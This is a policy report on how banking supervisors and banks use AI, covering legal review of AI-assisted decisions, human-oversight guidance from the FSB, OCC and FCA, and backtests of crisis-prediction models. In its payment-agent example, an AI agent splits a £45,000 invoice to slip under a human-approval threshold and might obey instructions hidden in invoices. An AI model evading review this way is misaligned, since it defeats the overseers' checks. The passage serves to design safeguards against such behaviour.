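The UK procedure for fines has the same main elements. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA sends the firm a warning notice with reasons, gives it at least 14 days to respond and normally lets it see the material the FCA relied on. Section 395 also requires the decision-makers to include at least one person who was not directly involved in establishing the evidence. An AI that both assembled the evidence and chose the penalty would be hard to reconcile with that section. The firm can then go to the Upper Tribunal, which can hear new evidence and decide the appropriate penalty itself. Poor reasons from the FCA may therefore matter less than poor reasons did in the Crédit Agricole cases.

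UK data protection law is now more permissive than the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most automated decisions about people if they come with safeguards, such as the right to have a person review the decision. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so a person's signature alone would probably not exempt it from the rules.

A US bank can demand a formal hearing before a fine under section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act becomes final. The federal banking agency must base its order on written findings, and a federal appeals court can review it. Banks have had less protection against orders to raise capital. In *FDIC v. Bank of Coushatta* (1991), a federal appeals court held that Congress had left these orders to the agency's discretion and that courts could not review them. If other courts took the same view, a US bank would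 find it harder than a euro area bank to challenge a capital figure that came from an AI.

### The EU AI Act and supervisors' own tools

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to public authorities that use AI, including EU institutions. Its heaviest duties, such as logging and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which the Act lists in Annex III. The list includes credit scoring of individuals, evaluation of job candidates and some uses in law enforcement, but not banking supervision. A tool that searches bank documents, such as the ECB's Athena, is therefore probably not high-risk.

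Tools that assess people are closer to the boundary. Heimdall reads forms about candidates a bank has already chosen, so it probably doesn't count as a recruitment system, though a lawyer could argue otherwise. An authority that investigates crimes would also have to check the entries on law enforcement.

Under the AI Act, a listed system can still avoid the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. This exemption doesn't override the SCHUFA judgment, in which the Court refused to treat a score as merely preparatory. An authority that relies on the exemption could therefore comply with the AI Act and still breach data protection law.

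The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but doesn't seem to have created a category for supervisors' tools. The duties for systems listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, but this delay doesn't cover the transparency duties for AI that interacts directly with people. An agent that wrote to a bank's compliance officer would therefore generally have to make clear that it was an AI.

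The European Central Bank (2026) wrote in its March opinion on the proposed amendments that they would not impose additional obligations on it as a banking supervisor, and that it did not need to apply the AI Act in its supervision. Its main point was that other authorities enforce the Act against banks. The opinion doesn't cover the ECB's duties when it uses AI itself.

### Can courts review a model more easily than a person?

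No court appears to have ruled on a supervisory decision prepared with AI. The closest case concerned a bank's own AI. The Dutch central bank had ordered the online bank Bunq to change how it checked its customers, but an appeal court found that the central bank had not sufficiently proved that Bunq's method broke the law, according to DutchNews.nl (2022). The court also faulted Bunq for not properly investigating some customers' income. The lack of rulings is weak evidence that supervisors' use of AI is legally safe, because a bank may not know that its supervisor used it.

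Legal duties to give reasons may also make human decisions look better reasoned than they are. Officials can settle on a number first and write the reasons later, and a judge usually sees only what they wrote. If a scoring model helped set the requirement, the authority could keep the model's inputs, settings and result. An expert could then rerun the model with the figure for empty offices corrected, which can't be done with a committee's discussion.

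This argument is strongest for simple models. In the same opinion, the European Central Bank argued that standard statistical methods such as logistic regression are transparent because a small, stable set of parameters fully explains how they work. It was defending banks' credit-scoring models, but a supervisor's scoring model could be transparent for the same reason.

The argument is much weaker for language models. Their explanation of an answer may not describe how they produced it, a second run may give a different answer, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model by the time the case reaches court. They are also very good at justifying an answer after the fact. An authority could test this by asking the model to justify both 2% and 2.5% for the bank with the office loans. If both drafts were equally convincing, neither would be much evidence that its number was right.

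A record of the model's output also doesn't show why an official accepted it. EU courts generally reject reasons that an institution first gives during the lawsuit, so the official would need to write down their reasons before then. A short, dated note from before the AI drafted anything would be better evidence of why the ECB chose 2.5% than a polished decision that the AI wrote afterwards.

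## Human oversight of AI in banks' risk management

Banks also have to decide how much to delegate to AI, and supervisors check how well people oversee the results. Authorities published a lot of advice on this in 2026. They mostly told banks to match human oversight to the harm an AI system could do, and very little of the advice is legally binding.

### Three groups of staff

Large banks usually divide risk work among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. Business staff, such as loan officers and traders, take risks and manage them from day to day. Risk managers and compliance officers set limits and challenge business staff's decisions. Internal auditors check whether the other two groups are doing their jobs and report to the board. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, included this division in the minimum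 standards it set for certain large banks in 2014.

Suppose a bank wants to use a predictive model to help decide on loans to small businesses. The lending team will use the model and be responsible for the losses. Risk managers first test it on loans that were not used to build it, and they might insist that a person decide every loan above £250,000. A year later, auditors review 100 of those larger loans to check that a person decided each one.

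Tests like these can stop a project. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gives an example in its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). A large bank built a machine learning model for its trading business but postponed it because it did not consistently beat the bank's existing model and its training data differed from the data it would process in use.

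AI could also weaken the division between the three groups. If the loan officer, the risk manager and the auditor all use the same language model to write, review and audit a credit proposal, the model may misread the same contract clause each time, so that the review and the audit fail to catch the error.

### Where AI enters risk work

Banks use predictive models to estimate which borrowers will stop paying. According to the FSB draft, one regional bank's models identified over 95% of the small-business loans that went bad in 2022, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble repaying. The bank contacted the borrowers it thought were at risk, and over 80% of them avoided default.

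A mediocre model could produce the same figures. Suppose 40 of 1,000 borrowers will default, and the model flags 38 of them along with 200 healthy ones. It has caught 95% of the bad loans, and 84% of the flagged borrowers would avoid default even if the bank never called them. The case study doesn't report how many healthy borrowers the bank's models flagged, which risk managers would need to know.

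Banks also use language models to prepare credit decisions. Another bank in the FSB draft cut the time needed to prepare a preliminary credit proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. Its software extracted financial data with just over 80% accuracy. If that means nearly one figure in five was wrong, a proposal with 30 figures would contain five or six errors, and the person approving the loan would have to check all 30 against the accounts.

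One large bank has an AI agent that looks for new scams and proposes rules for detecting them. Fraud analysts approve every rule before the bank uses it. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by over 20% in a year, although other things may have contributed. The analysts can approve rules but could never approve each alert, because the bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day. A bad rule could block thousands of customers' cards, so the analysts need to see how each proposed rule would have treated past payments.

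Liquidity management means keeping enough cash to pay the bank's depositors and other creditors on time. The FSB lists liquidity forecasting among current uses of AI in trading and asset management. If a model forecasts withdrawals of £300 million next week, a cautious treasurer might hold £400 million. A model trained on calm years will probably underestimate withdrawals in a bank run, when the treasurer has the least time to check its forecast.

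Compliance staff use AI to check customers' identities, look for money laundering and review marketing material. Some firms also have generative AI collect evidence from several sources and write up money-laundering investigations. As with the ECB's document summaries, an investigator can check what the write-up includes much more easily than what it leaves out.

### What the FSB changed between June and October

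The FSB published the final version of its 12 practices on 15 October 2026. The tenth concerns human oversight. In the June draft, the FSB listed two alternatives to keeping a human in the loop: a human on the loop, who steps in when necessary, and a human in command, who sets the limits within which the AI works. It also wanted firms to have a way to shut a system down and customers a way to appeal.

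According to the FSB draft, reviewers need the ability, the authority and an incentive to intervene if oversight is to be effective. Banks can reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions, and investigate those who approve everything or constantly override the AI. For AI agents that handle money, the draft suggests human approval or a second signature for transactions above a set value, no direct access to payment systems, and a record of every transaction.

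The final version is stricter about agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now considers closer human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person. A trigger could be the size of a payment, a payee the bank has never dealt with, or an attempt to open a database the agent does not normally need.

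The change is partly in emphasis. The June draft already mentioned approval checkpoints and value thresholds, but only in a long list of steps that some firms take. The Greek news site Infocom reports that the final version bases the intensity of oversight on a system's importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. The draft listed the same five factors.

The FSB also dropped its June suggestion that firms with many agents adapt their human resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison has some appeal, because an employee has a manager, an identity card and limited permissions, and the bank can suspend her. But an employee who has handled payments well for a year will probably continue to do so, whereas an agent may behave differently the day after an update. In the final text, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*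 (2026), the FSB warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and that new tools or prompts can change what they do. A bank should therefore retest an agent after such a change, even if the agent has a good record.

In response to the FSB's June draft, the trade association GFMA (2026), which represents firms in global financial markets, asked the FSB to keep to broad principles and not let its practices and case studies become prescriptive rules. AI Standards Lab instead objected that the FSB assumes a stable supply of people able to oversee AI. The FSB also wants banks to be able to provide some AI-enabled services manually if a supplier fails. A bank whose staff have not assessed a loan by hand for five years may be unable to oversee an AI that assesses loans or to do the work itself.

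### The OCC's test for human overseers

In April the OCC (2026) and two other US agencies replaced their guidance, some of it from 2011 or earlier, on how banks should manage the risks of models. The new guidance leaves out generative AI and agents as too new and fast-changing, according to a passage quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026). On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing these systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term. National Law Review describes the framework's six pillars, and the right-hand column below applies them to an invented agent that pays invoices.

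| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | It may pay invoices but not borrow money |
| Risk | What happens if it gets something wrong | A customer loses money that the bank may not recover |
| Control | Safeguards against unauthorised or unsafe actions | A person approves payments above a set value |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named manager watches the agent and can stop it |
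| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Staff can make urgent payments by hand |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Auditors send in test invoices every quarter |

The OCC wants human involvement to depend on how much harm a system could do, how much it does alone and whether anyone can reverse its actions. The sophistication of the software matters less. A simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

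A reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or stop what the system does. A reviewer who sees only the payee's name and the amount lacks information, and one who must find her manager before stopping the agent lacks authority. Under the OCC's similar standard, a person who monitors a system without approving each action must be able to intervene in practice. If payments leave within two seconds and the bank can't recall them, someone watching a screen can't stop the payment she has just seen, only later ones.

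### Singapore, Hong Kong and the FCA

In 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, reviewed how banks manage AI models. In November 2025, it proposed guidelines for all financial firms. It wants firms to rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Including reliance is useful because even a simple model can do a lot of damage if nobody notices its mistakes.

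Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission wants firms to match their controls to what an AI application may do and the harm it could cause, and is explicit that people need not approve every output or action, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. The Commission surveyed 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026 and found that 30% of the firms covered already used AI agents.

On 19 October, the FCA published observations from its testing with firms during the year. One firm had an independent ethics panel review proposed uses of AI before deployment. The Paypers reports that others added governance only after deployment, or did not update their monitoring as their systems changed. Like the FSB, the FCA looks for triggers that pass a case to a person. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees each model day to day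 and who is ultimately accountable.

The FCA also intends its existing rules on reporting major incidents to cover significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500. If a reviewer stops a duplicate payment of £45,000 just before it is sent, nobody loses money, and the FCA would probably never hear of it unless the firm had to report it. Reports of such cases from many firms could reveal a common fault that each firm had taken for a one-off.

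### Which texts bind firms

None of the new texts creates a legal duty. The FSB cannot bind anyone and describes its practices as a menu of options. The OCC wrote its framework as a resource for examiners, and the FCA's observations set no new regulatory expectations. Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence, although MAS considers compliance with them when it assesses a firm's risk.

Older rules bind firms whether or not they use AI. The OCC can enforce its 2014 standards for large banks. UK firms must follow the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires them to seek good outcomes for retail customers. From December 2027, EU law will require lenders to have humans oversee any AI they use to score individuals' credit. If a bank's AI agent quotes a customer the wrong interest rate, the bank is responsible, just as it would be for an employee's mistake.

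Non-binding advice can still influence what banks do. An examiner working from a list of six pillars will probably ask why a bank has nothing under one of them, and a bank that wants a smooth inspection will prepare an answer. GFMA's request to the FSB suggests that firms expect voluntary practices to become requirements in effect in this way.

### What UK firms report

The earlier figures on UK firms' use of AI come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 84 (80%) had deployed agents, and people still made and carried out most of the decisions that these agents supported. If none of the other 91 respondents used agents, the share among all 196 would be 43%.

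Firms give these agents little authority. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy, which would be about two firms if the figure refers to the 105 firms. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, make trades or start payments. Mistakes in these actions do the most harm, so firms' practice broadly fits what the authorities recommend.

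The survey records who formally makes a decision but not how carefully they make it. It would count a loan officer who accepts every recommendation within seconds as the decision-maker, even though that officer would fail the OCC's test. Experiments provide better evidence of how often reviewers catch an AI's errors.

The ten respondents that used the most AI ran 43% of all the systems reported and 62% of those that mattered most to the firms using them. So the quality of oversight at these ten probably matters more than the average across the sample.

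Legal 500 warns that both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between 2024 and 2026, so the rise from 75% to 86% in the share of firms using AI does not establish that use grew. A change in respondents alone could produce this rise. For example, if 90% of large firms and 50% of small firms used AI in both years, a sample in which 62.5% of the firms were large would give 75%, and one in which 90% were large would give 86%.

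The figures for generative AI are even harder to compare. Generative AI made up 56% of AI systems in 2026, while foundation models (large general-purpose models that other tools are built on) made up 17% of AI use cases in 2024. One system can have several uses, and the two categories overlap only partly. Generative AI has very likely spread, but these figures don't measure by how much.

### A payment agent with a £10,000 threshold

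Suppose a bank is one of the few that let an AI agent start payments. The agent pays about 2,000 invoices a day for business customers, and a person must approve any payment above £10,000. About 60 payments a day exceed that threshold, and at five minutes each, one reviewer needs five hours to check them.

If only payments above a threshold need human review, a fraudster can avoid it by sending five fake invoices for £9,000 instead of one for £45,000, and the AI agent will pay them all. The agent might also split payments itself. If the bank has told it to pay suppliers on time, it may find that small payments leave at once while large ones wait for hours, and pay a genuine £45,000 invoice in five parts. No money goes missing, but a payment large enough to need review has gone out without it. The FSB warns about AI interpreting goals in unexpected ways like this.

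A cumulative limit counters fraudsters who split a large sum into payments small enough to avoid approval. The bank could require approval once payments to one payee would pass £10,000 within seven days. If a fraudster tried to take £45,000 in five payments of £9,000, the first would go through, but the second would bring the total to £18,000 and be held for review, so the customer would lose £9,000 instead of £45,000. The fraudster could get around this limit by invoicing under five company names, so a person should also approve the first payment to any new payee. The bank's payment system should track the totals and enforce the limit, because the AI agent making the payments could misread its instructions or obey an instruction hidden in an invoice.

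These extra triggers give reviewers more work. A baker who buys £4,000 of flour three times a week would now need approval for the third delivery. If approvals rise from 60 to 150 a day, reviewing them takes 12.5 hours, and the bank needs three reviewers instead of one. It could save some of that time by setting higher limits for established suppliers.

The threshold also fails when too many approval requests arrive at once. Suppose a fault makes the agent resubmit old invoices, and 600 requests arrive two hours before the payment deadline. Three reviewers would have 36 seconds for each. A person would still approve every large payment, but nobody can compare an invoice with the original order in 36 seconds. A fraudster could also cause such a surge to hide a fake invoice. The cumulative limit would not help, since it only adds to the queue.

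In this case the bank needs a rate limit and a circuit breaker, both of which the OCC mentions. If a normal day brings 150 requests, the payment system could suspend the agent after 40 in an hour and hold every payment that nobody has approved. Staff would find the cause before restarting the agent. Some customers' wage and rent payments would fall due in the meantime, so the bank would also need people who can make urgent payments by hand. Raising the approval threshold to £50,000 would shorten the queue more easily, but the original £45,000 invoice would then be paid without anyone reviewing it.

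A fraudster who has broken into an established supplier's email account could still get a single £8,000 invoice paid by asking for the money to go to a new bank account. To catch this, the bank would have to treat any change of account details as a new payee, whatever the amount.

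## Tests of models and examiners on past data

An authority can test a model on past data before letting it influence which banks to inspect or when to raise a capital buffer. Economists who have tested early-warning models for banking crises this way disagree about whether machine learning beats older statistical methods. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they set up the tests.

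### Random splits and splits by date

A flexible model can memorise the cases it learned from, including coincidences that will never recur, so its accuracy on those cases is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. Researchers therefore train a model on some cases and test it on others. In five-fold cross-validation, for example, they divide the data at random into five groups, train the model on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat this until they have tested it on every group.

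A random split works well for cases that have little to do with each other, such as card payments by different customers, but financial crises often hit many countries at once. *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction* (Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues, 2021) uses data on 17 countries, 15 of which entered a crisis in 2008. A random split puts some countries' figures for 2007 in the training data and others' in the test data. The model can then learn from the United States that the 2007 figures preceded a crisis and use this to "predict" the British crisis, although nobody had that information in 2007.

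Bluwstein and colleagues measured how much this helps a model. Their main measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen pre-crisis year than to a randomly chosen calm one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. With a random split, their best model reached 0.91. When they kept all countries' figures for the same year on the same side of the split, along with both of the years before any one crisis, it fell to 0.77. Most of the drop came from 2008, because the training data no longer included any country's figures from the run-up to that crisis. This is direct evidence for Danielsson and Uthemann's argument that models perform poorly on crises unlike earlier ones.

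They also tested a variable with no economic content. They took the average credit growth of all countries, which has one value per year, and shuffled the values among the years. A model trained only on these shuffled values reached an AUC of 0.82, because each value identified a year and the model had learned which years were bad. A standard regression using all 12 real indicators scored no better. Leaving each country out of its own global average removed most of the problem, and the AUC of global credit growth on its own fell to 0.58.

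Splitting the data by date is closer to how an authority would use a model. The researcher trains the model on what people knew at some date, records its forecast, then moves to a later date and repeats. *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2018) shows that even this takes care. Its models estimate whether a crisis will begin in five to twelve quarters. At the start of 2006, nobody could yet be sure whether the middle of 2003 had been such a warning period, because twelve quarters had not yet passed. For a forecast made at the start of 2006, the researchers therefore generally trained the models only on data up to the first quarter of 2003.

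### Seventeen countries since 1870

Bluwstein and four colleagues, three of the five from the Bank of England, started with data on 17 rich countries from 1870 to 2016. They excluded the world wars, the later years of the Great Depression, the aftermath of each crisis and years with missing data. Of the remaining 1,249 country-years, 95 fell one or two years before one of 49 crises.

The researchers compared several machine learning methods with logistic regression, which adds up weighted indicators and turns the total into a probability. The best method in their main test was extremely randomised trees, which averages the results of hundreds of decision trees. The first column of results in the table comes from a random split of the data that kept the two years before each crisis together.

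| Model | AUC, random split | AUC, split by date, 1946–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely randomised trees | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Support vector machine | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Neural network | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Single decision tree | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The difference between 0.87 and 0.82 could matter a lot to an authority. If both models are set to catch 80% of pre-crisis years, the trees raise a false alarm in 18% of calm years and the regression in 31%. Each false alarm might lead an authority to restrain lending unnecessarily.

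When the researchers split the data by date (second column), none of the differences between models was statistically significant. From 2004 to 2016, the trees and the regression both scored 0.87.

Bluwstein and colleagues rely mainly on the random split, with good reason, because a split by date leaves too few crises to tell the models apart. The data contain hardly any years after 2008 on which to test a model that has learned from 2008. The trees beat regression by at least 0.04 in AUC under every version of the random split, including the strictest. Their advantage therefore probably does not come only from leaked information, but nobody has shown that it would hold in real forecasting.

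They used Shapley values to divide each risk score among the indicators that produced it. The most important indicators were credit growth and the slope of the yield curve (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates), both at home and abroad. An authority that has to give reasons for a decision could use this breakdown, though it explains only the model's score, not the causes of crises. The researchers describe these indicators as signs of vulnerability, not necessarily triggers.

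### Fifteen countries since 1970

Beutel, von Schweinitz and a co-author reached the opposite conclusion. Two of the three worked at Germany's central bank. They used quarterly data on 15 rich countries and 22 crises since 1970. From the third quarter of 2005 to the end of 2016, they made a new forecast every quarter using only earlier data.

They measured "relative usefulness", which compares a model with an authority that always raises the alarm or never does. If *m* is the share of pre-crisis quarters that the model misses and *f* is the share of calm quarters in which it raises a false alarm, and the authority minds both errors equally, then

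usefulness = 1 − *m* − *f*.

A perfect model scores 1, and a score of 0 means the authority could do as well by ignoring the model. The models scored as follows using all ten indicators.

| Model | On the data it learned from | On later data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Single decision tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.96 | −0.06 |
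| Support vector machine | 0.93 | −0.19 |

The random forest went from nearly perfect to useless. Beutel and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning the model learned chance features of the data as if they were real patterns. They also argue that a score of 0.99 should have aroused suspicion. Suppose the true chance of a crisis is 80% in half of all cases and 20% in the other half. An authority that knew this exactly and raised the alarm in the riskier half would still miss 20% of crises and raise a false alarm in 20% of calm periods, so it would score only 0.6. A model that scores much higher has probably learned chance features of the data.

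The regression still outperformed the machine learning models after changes to the crisis database, the starting year, the treatment of trends and the relative weight given to the two errors, although some machine learning models did better with particular sets of indicators. When given only general economic indicators such as growth and inflation, every model did worse than using no model.

This test relies too heavily on one event. The test data include about 60 pre-crisis quarters, but these come from only nine crises, most of them part of the global crisis of 2008. The results show that regression would have warned many countries about that crisis, but not that it would warn them about a future one.

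### How much the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree less than their main findings suggest. Bluwstein and colleagues found a clear advantage for machine learning only when they split the data randomly. Beutel and colleagues argue that random splits favour complex models, which gain most from having seen nearly identical cases. When both groups split the data by date, Bluwstein and colleagues found no significant difference, and Beutel and colleagues found that regression was better.

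Some disagreement remains, since machine learning forecast no worse than regression in one study and much worse in the other. The longer dataset has more than twice as many crises, which gives a flexible model more to learn from. It also includes the slope of the yield curve and global credit growth, neither of which Beutel and colleagues used. If several indicators matter mainly in combination, such as rapid credit growth with an inverted yield curve, trees can detect this without a researcher specifying the combination in advance, whereas a standard regression can't.

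The result may also depend on how many crises a model can learn from before its first forecast. In an earlier study, Holopainen and Sarlin split their data at the same date as Beutel and colleagues but found that machine learning outperformed the other methods. Beutel and colleagues suspect that the training data explain most of the difference. More than 95% of the pre-crisis periods in the earlier study fell in the test window, so the first forecasts relied on a handful of examples. The models tested by Beutel and colleagues could learn from nearly 60% of the pre-crisis periods before the first forecast.

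An authority choosing a model today has good reason to start with a regression and require anything more complex to beat it on later data. Regression is also easier to explain to a bank or a court. But both studies use data that end in 2016 and methods older than today's large AI models. Beutel and colleagues say that more sophisticated methods or larger datasets might change the result.

Either way, both studies weaken Danielsson and Uthemann's claim that models will not help much with predicting crises, because even a simple regression did far better than chance.

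### Combining 26 models

An authority can combine several models instead of choosing one. *Answering the Queen* (Fouliard, Howell and Rey, 2021) combines 26 crisis-prediction models, including regressions, random forests and models that central banks already used, and changes their weights as evidence comes in.

One of their rules gives each model a weight proportional to exp(−*ηL*), where *L* is the model's total past error and *η* sets how quickly the weights react. With *η* = 1 and two models whose total errors are 1 and 3, the first gets 88% of the weight and the second gets 12%. The authority doesn't need to know in advance which theory of crises is right, and it can see which models it is currently relying on.

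The researchers wanted to identify the three years before a crisis, so they had to wait 12 quarters to score each forecast. By then, the models that had given the best warning might no longer be the best to follow.

A mathematical guarantee limits how much worse the combination can do than the best fixed mix of the 26 models. According to the abstract of *Answering the Queen*, the method will also outperform any single model "asymptotically", meaning given enough data. The researchers had 139 quarters, from 1985 to 2019. For 26 models over that period, their formula gives a maximum average shortfall of about 0.22 per quarter, even with the best choice of *η* and no delay in feedback. They measure error as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so always predicting a 50% chance gives an error of 0.25. The guarantee is therefore very weak over this period, and the case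 for the method depends on its results.

Fouliard and colleagues report that correct signals were high relative to false alarms in most cases across seven countries. This is promising, but those countries have had few crises since 1985. Most of the tests also used economic figures that statistical agencies may have revised later, so the models may have had better data than anyone had at the time. The researchers checked this for France and the UK by using the figures as first published, but this left them with 122 variables instead of 244 and excluded the important ones on housing and credit. They also acknowledge that their method can't predict a type of crisis that has never happened, such as one caused by a cyberattack, and adding more models wouldn't fix that.

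### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even an accurate model raises mostly false alarms when the problem it looks for is rare. Suppose an authority supervises 10,000 firms, 100 of which are in trouble, and its model catches 90% of the troubled firms but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The model would flag 90 troubled firms and 495 sound ones.

| | In trouble | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
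| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts are correct, or about 15%. The model is still useful, because a supervisor who picked firms at random would find trouble in 1% of them. An alert could justify a phone call or a request for data, but an authority that automatically restricted every flagged firm would be wrong about 85% of the time.

Catching more troubled firms would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct. If the model caught all 100, about 17% of its alerts would be correct. If it instead wrongly flagged only 1% of healthy firms, it would raise 189 alerts, and almost half would be correct. A second, equally accurate model could also raise the share. If it re-examined the 585 flagged firms and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 106 alerts, 81 of them correct. But it would also dismiss nine of the troubled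 firms, and two models trained on the same returns would probably share many mistakes.

A vendor could make the same model look much better without lying by testing it on 500 troubled firms and 500 healthy ones. The model would then raise 475 alerts, of which 450, or about 95%, would be right. The AUC wouldn't reveal the difference, because it doesn't depend on how common trouble is. An authority should therefore ask how many alerts the model would raise among its own firms, and how many of those would be right.

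The share of correct alerts also changes with the economy. If a recession put 10% of the 10,000 firms in trouble and the model's error rates stayed the same, two thirds of its alerts would be correct. Beutel and colleagues had a related problem in one of their checks. Pre-crisis quarters were fairly rare in the training data but made up 68% of the test data, so the models' crisis probabilities were at first too low.

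The same arithmetic applies to crisis models. When Bluwstein and colleagues set their models to catch 80% of the 95 pre-crisis years, about 27% of the trees' alerts and about 18% of the regression's would have been right. Some of the other alerts still had value, because they came more than two years before a crisis or when neighbouring countries were in trouble. Experiments can show better than past data what people do with alerts that are usually wrong.

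### How consistent are bank examiners?

Models that predict the failure of individual banks have more cases to learn from than crisis models. They can also use balance sheet data, which don't go back far enough for most crisis models. In a 2016 study, Tanaka, Kinkyo and Hamori found that random forests predicted bank failures better than logistic regression. Beutel and colleagues point out that this result also comes from cross-validation. Splitting the data at random can overstate the accuracy of a bank-level model too. If a bank files six quarters of terrible returns before it collapses, and four of them are in the training data, the model can classify the other two correctly because they resemble those four. A fairer test would keep all of a bank's returns in either the training data or the test data, and would test the model on banks that failed later than those it was trained on.

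Other models predict the ratings that supervisors give. Ratings provide far more data than failures, because every bank gets a rating and few banks fail. But a model trained on ratings learns to imitate examiners, so it matters how good the examiners are.

*Noisy Experts?* (2024), by Agarwal, Morais, Seru and Shue, studies the ratings of US banks. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (weak) on components such as capital, earnings and management, and also give it an overall rating. The paper found that ratings often differed substantially from what an algorithm would have given, and that the examiner's identity helped to predict the rating even for banks with similar finances. On average, examiners gave the quality of management, the most subjective component, about half the weight in the overall rating. They also differed in how much weight they gave to more objective components,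 such as capital.

Suppose two examiners agree that a bank's management deserves a 4 and its capital a 1. The first gives management 70% of the weight and arrives at 3.1, while the second gives it 30% and arrives at 1.9. After rounding, the first rates the bank a 3 and the second a 2, even though they agree on both scores. Such differences matter because examiners' discretion, the economists found, had lasting effects on how much capital banks held and how much they lent.

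This supports Machado's hope that AI could make supervision more consistent. But consistency alone isn't enough, since an algorithm that gave every bank a 2 would be consistent without distinguishing weak banks from strong ones. When the economists replaced examiners' discretion with a simple algorithm, predictions of banks' health became worse, so the examiners' judgement contained useful information as well as noise. Moderate limits on discretion made ratings more informative and less noisy.

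An authority could apply this by having a model propose a rating and letting the examiner move it by one point if she gives written reasons. If the model proposes a 2 from a bank's figures but the bank's chief executive ignores the risk managers, the examiner could give it a 3. She would need a colleague's agreement to give it a 4. This limits the damage one unusual examiner can do while still using what examiners learn at the bank.

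The finding doesn't show whether examiners judge better than software or just have more information. An examiner has met the bank's managers and read confidential files. A more advanced model with the same files might match her, but a test that gives the model only the bank's published accounts can't show whether it would.

### Testing language models on old documents

A language model that reads supervisory files is harder to test on past data, because splitting the data by date may not work. If a supervisor gives it an inspection report from 2007 and asks whether the bank will survive, the model may have been trained on later books and news articles that contain the answer. Removing the bank's name helps only partly, since its size, home city and type of lending may be enough to identify it. The shuffled credit figures exposed the same weakness, except that here the model could recognise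 the bank as well as the year.

The safest test uses events that took place after the developer finished training the model. The ECB, which carried out 163 on-site inspections in 2025, could run such a test on new inspections. Before each one, the model would read the documents that the supervisory team already had and list the weaknesses it expected. The ECB would seal the list until the inspection ended, then compare it with the inspectors' findings. It should also ask the team for its own list, to see whether the model finds anything that supervisors would have missed.

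Inspectors' findings are an imperfect test of the model's warnings because inspectors may not check everything the model flags. If the model flagged a bank's IT supplier and the inspectors looked only at the bank's loans, the warning would count as a false alarm even if it was right. The ECB could add a few of the model's warnings to the list of issues inspectors check, without telling them which ones came from the model.

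Software also makes it easier to mistake chance correlations for real patterns. In her speech *Evidence-based supervision* (Buch, 2025), Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, described a tool called Gabi that can build and refine many regression models at once. If a supervisor tries 1,000 indicators that have nothing to do with bank losses, about 50 will appear related at the usual 5% significance level. Beutel and colleagues chose their indicators in advance partly to avoid this. Buch presents such tools as a way to check whether a result is robust, which is safer than letting the tool pick the model that fits best and trusting it without a test on new data.

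### Outcomes that supervisors changed

Past data include the effects of supervision. Suppose 100 banks lend heavily against offices, and half of them would fail if left alone. Supervisors make 60 of these banks raise capital, and all 60 survive. Of the other 40, 20 fail. The recorded failure rate is 20%, so a model trained on these records will underestimate how dangerous this lending is. If the authority then relaxes supervision because the model's score is low, more banks will fail than the model predicts.

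The same problem affects how researchers count errors. Bluwstein and colleagues note that some of their model's false alarms may have been real dangers that policymakers averted. Including past interventions in the data would help, but supervisors intervene mostly at banks that already look weak, so a naive model might wrongly show interventions as a cause of failure.

Buch similarly notes that supervisors are hard to judge by their results, because many other things affect how banks perform. She also warns of a "risk assessment paradox", in which tools based on past data may become less useful when supervisors most need to look ahead. She thinks supervisors should compare several models and apply judgement to the results. She considers qualitative judgement indispensable because nobody can measure everything that makes a bank safe. That view is plausible, but she doesn't test it in her speech.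 The US evidence on examiners suggests that this judgement is partly valuable and partly noise.

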